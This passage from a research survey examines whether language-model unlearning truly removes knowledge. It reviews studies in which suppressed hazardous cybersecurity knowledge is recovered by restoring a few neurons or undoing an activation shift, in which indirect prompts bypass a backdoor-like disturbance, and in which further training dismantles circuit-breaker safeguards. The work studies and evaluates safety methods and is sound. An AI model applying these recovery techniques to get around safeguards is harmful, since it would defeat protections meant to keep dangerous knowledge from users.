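Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did something similar with published models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when choosing a letter from A to D. But 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer's text the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

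In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some correct answers back to the top, but it could also have put back a little of the lost knowledge. The result for two other methods doesn't have this problem. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on these questions in one common direction, and removing that shift raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction shared by all the questions can't contain hundreds of separate answers, so removing the shift couldn't have supplied them.

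The suppression took two main forms, according to 新智元. Gradient ascent and three related methods let the model work towards the answer, then suppressed it in the last layers. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seemed to work more like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that scrambled the model's later computations. If unlearning Harry Potter worked this way, a question that didn't resemble the books might not trigger the disturbance, and the model could answer it normally. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would explain how an indirect prompt can reach knowledge that a direct one can't.

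## Knowledge worked out again rather than remembered

A model with no stored knowledge of the target can also answer an indirect prompt correctly by working the knowledge out again. Algorithms are a good test of this because a skilled programmer who has never heard of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, might invent an equivalent to solve a problem.

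### Twenty unlearned algorithms

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* reports experiments on three small language models and 20 well-known algorithms. The researchers made each model unlearn one algorithm at a time, then gave it programming problems that called for that algorithm.

The unlearning had two stages. First, fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions about the algorithm as if it had never heard of it. To get example answers, the researchers replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, recorded the model's confused responses, and put the name back. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each question, and training rewarded those that another model judged readable and free of knowledge of the algorithm. Some questions named the algorithm and asked about its uses, while others described a problem and asked for the method.

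In the recovery test, each problem had a time limit that only an efficient method could meet. The model could run code, submit solutions and revise them for up to 20 rounds, with a copy of itself commenting on its failures. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all 20 algorithms.

| Model | No hint | Hint with the general idea | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
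| Qwen3‑4B‑Thinking, original | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3‑4B‑Thinking, unlearned | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3‑4B‑Instruct, original | 38.0 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3‑4B‑Instruct, unlearned | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma‑4‑12B, original | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma‑4‑12B, unlearned | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models. They include KMP, which searches a text for a phrase, and Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. The algorithms that were recovered were mostly simple. The unlearned Qwen3‑4B‑Thinking recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in 96% of attempts. Comments on failed attempts made that model succeed more often but didn't help it recover any additional algorithms.

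Hints more than doubled the unlearned models' success but made little difference to the original models, which could presumably recall the algorithm from the problem alone. One would expect this if the unlearned models were working out the algorithm from its description, although the hints could also have helped them recall what they had partly forgotten.

Some unlearned models beat the originals, as in the case of 37.5% against 0.8% described earlier. With step-by-step hints, the unlearned Qwen3‑4B‑Instruct also scored 75.0% on breadth-first search, an elementary way of exploring a network, while its original scored 1.6%. The original surely knew breadth-first search, so the gap must come from how the two versions use the hints. The researchers report 128 attempts per algorithm, but all 20 of this unlearned model's scores with step-by-step hints are multiples of one sixteenth, so the 37.5%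 may be 6 successes out of 16. Even with only 16 attempts, chance could hardly explain the gap between 37.5% and 0.8%.

### Whether the algorithms were gone

To check that the unlearning had worked, the researchers asked each model roughly 50 questions about the algorithm and had a judge model rate every answer five times. On average, 90% to 96% of the answers revealed nothing, depending on the model.

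These averages include some weak cases, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, where the figure was only 72 to 82%. The unlearned Gemma solved Dijkstra problems in 88% of attempts without hints, compared with 52% for the original, and some of that success probably came from memory.

More generally, the check counted refusals as forgetting, because the judge was told to treat an algorithm as forgotten if an answer didn't contain enough information to tell. The training had rewarded such uninformative answers. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, but a model that had only learned to withhold what it knew would get the same score.

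The training may also have distorted the recovery test in the other direction. It penalised correct statements of the algorithm's central steps even when the model presented them as a fresh derivation, so an unlearned model may have learned to avoid the algorithm and so do worse than a model that had never encountered it. The researchers treat the unlearned model's success rate as an approximate upper limit on the ability to reinvent the algorithm. That makes sense if leftover memory can only help, but if the model avoids the algorithm, the true ability could be higher. However, the researchers kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data, and the models' success with step-by-step hints suggests that they were usually still willing to write the code.

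Another experiment stopped the original models from writing the algorithm's name, without changing their weights, by giving zero probability at every step to tokens that could begin it. The models still wrote misspellings such as "Dijsktra" and "DJikstra", so the researchers blocked more tokens over several rounds. Across four models, two of them larger than those in the main experiment, success without hints fell by 23 percentage points on average. A small part of this drop may be a side effect of blocking tokens that also occur in ordinary words, since scores on general coding and mathematics tests fell by 4 and 6 points. But the name evidently helps a model recall the method even when it comes from the model's own reasoning rather than the prompt.

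Blocking the name barely changed Qwen3‑4B‑Thinking's score on KMP, which went from 100% to 99%, but unlearning reduced it to zero. Unlearning KMP therefore did much more than cut the link to the name. The score on Pollard's rho, a method for factorising numbers, fell from 75% to zero in both experiments. Since the model failed at it when only the name was blocked and its knowledge was intact, its failure after unlearning is not evidence that the knowledge was gone.

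### Cities inferred from distances

A model can also work out suppressed knowledge during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer a fact from hints scattered across many training documents even if every statement of that fact were deleted.

The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a code such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT‑3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on 25,225 short examples giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a named one. Every named city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances. No single example was enough to identify a coded city.

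When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five cities at random. In five-option questions about local dishes, where the four wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of their probability on the right dish. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a model that hadn't trained on them, it did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably combined the evidence during training rather than when answering the question.

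The experiment made the inference easier than it would be in ordinary text. Every prompt explained that the codes stood for real cities, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing else. The cities also had to be famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models tended to answer Istanbul. GPT‑3.5 already knew Paris well, so it only had to infer that City 50337 was Paris. An answer about French food then combined that inference with retrieved knowledge, much as an answer based on a chain of facts does.

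Even so, this result means that deleting a name may not be enough to remove a person or character from a model. If the remaining text describes the target well enough, a model may learn that the descriptions belong together and connect them to other things it has learned. GPT‑4 did better than GPT‑3.5 on the same tasks. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer complex dangerous facts this way, but the best models are now far more capable, so that judgement may no longer hold.

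### Models that never read the text

Filtering a subject out of the training data produces a model that was never trained on it, which most unlearning experiments lack. The stricter filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed 8 to 9% of documents to keep out one area of hazardous biology. The resulting models did about as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. They scored at chance on questions about the filtered subject when they had to rate each answer separately and couldn't compare the options.

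These models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on forbidden subjects. This difference would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents it from forming.

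Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They had reason to worry about small fragments because OpenAI's GPT‑2 had picked up basic French in 2019 from stray phrases in English documents. After token filtering, models with 1.8 billion weights scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only a little in biology. They predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew.

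Token filtering came in two versions. One replaced medical words with a placeholder, and the other left them visible but never trained the model to predict them. Models trained with the second version needed much less further training to learn medicine, so they had apparently picked up something from seeing the words. This agrees with the city experiment, in which models also learned something they were never trained to state.

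A simple probe on the filtered models' activations separated medical words from other words almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. So a model that knows almost no medicine can still represent whether a word is medical. If a probe detects the subject in an unlearned model, that doesn't by itself show that the facts survived. Finer distinctions within the subject would be better evidence.

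Slow relearning does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) reports that adding suppression training during pretraining made medicine harder to relearn than filtering alone did. Something in those models must obstruct learning, because they can hardly know less about medicine than a filtered model does. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting an unfiltered model's weights in an equivalent form, which left its behaviour unchanged, made it slower to relearn than one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

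A model can also seem to have lost knowledge when it has only become less likely to use certain words. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which removes biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, corrects for this by readjusting the model's general bias toward each token before measuring how well it predicts biological text.

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for every kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, which it can't do with a date.

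### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models 1,000 questions along with the research summaries the questions were based on. The filtered models now did well, since they could read the answer. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries this way, but no combination of safeguards held when the models were given the summaries and also trained further on the subject. A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from a model's ability to use supplied information. It could withhold a subject from the model and let only trusted users connect the model to a database on that subject.

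Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this problem limits every form of unlearning. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts and features, and theorems, which a model can derive from them. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define the tiger again in one sentence, and the model can then reason about tigers. If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the unlearned one and *x* a question about the target, the claim is

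*M*′(context + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

The argument also applies to a model that never saw a tiger, so better unlearning can't solve the problem. Removing "striped" as well would stop the reconstruction but damage the model's knowledge of zebras, the same conflict that arose with horses and donkeys. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent certain uses must also filter prompts and answers. They exclude privacy requests from this conclusion, because the aim there is to withdraw someone's data.

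This argument rests on examples, with no measurements, and is weaker the more the context has to contain. If the context redefines "tiger", the model can infer only what follows from the definition and its other knowledge. It might guess that tigers hunt, as cats do, but not that some live in Sumatra. A phone number can't be derived from other knowledge, so the context would have to include the whole number, and the model would reveal nothing new to the user. The argument is therefore strong for concepts and skills, whose parts have many other uses, and weak for arbitrary facts.

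### Telling retrieval from reconstruction

The difference between a tiger and a phone number suggests a way to judge individual answers. Let *p* be the probability that a model never trained on the target would produce a certain detail from the same prompt. The detail then carries

−log₂ *p* bits

of information that neither the prompt nor general knowledge supplies. A birthday, with *p* = 1/365, carries about 8.5 bits. A moustache on a plumber whom the prompt describes as having a moustache carries almost none. If an unlearned model produces many such bits more often than luck allows, they must come from memory.

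Arbitrary details are the best evidence that a model remembers something, because they are hard to work out from the question. For example, the father of one invented author in the *TOFU* benchmark is a civil engineer. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", and the models still answered that he was a civil engineer. Nothing in the question implies this, although a common profession is easier to guess than a date. On such indirect questions, an unlearning method reduced leaks by only 7% and a prompt filter by only 11%. Kim and colleagues' own method, which checks the drafted answer against a list of forgotten facts, reduced them by 69%.

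With algorithms, it is harder to tell whether a model remembered the solution or worked it out again, because the problem largely determines the solution. The wording may still indicate which happened. In a published example, the model that couldn't write Dijkstra's name planned to "relax all edges". "Relax" is the textbook term for updating a distance, and no description of a shortest-route problem would lead anyone to choose it. If an unlearned model used such terms unprompted, its solution would look much more like a memory than one written in its own words.

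Success with few cues also suggests retrieval, as when two words were enough for Mario. But even a short prompt can narrow the possible solutions a great deal. The bare statement of Kadane's problem contains no hint, yet it constrains the solution so much that a capable programmer can work it out. Success that rises steadily as more description is given suggests reconstruction, though it doesn't rule out retrieval, because a damaged memory may need more cues than an intact one.

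The never-trained model's score is stronger evidence than either of these signs because it measures *p* directly. O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone could unlearn the filtered subject from the unfiltered model, then ask it and the filtered model the same indirect questions. The filtered model would still be an imperfect baseline if the filter had missed some text on the subject, as happened with French in GPT‑2's training data. But it would reveal correct answers that require no knowledge at all. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the multiple-choice test from which O'Brien and colleagues took their questions, which is why they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.
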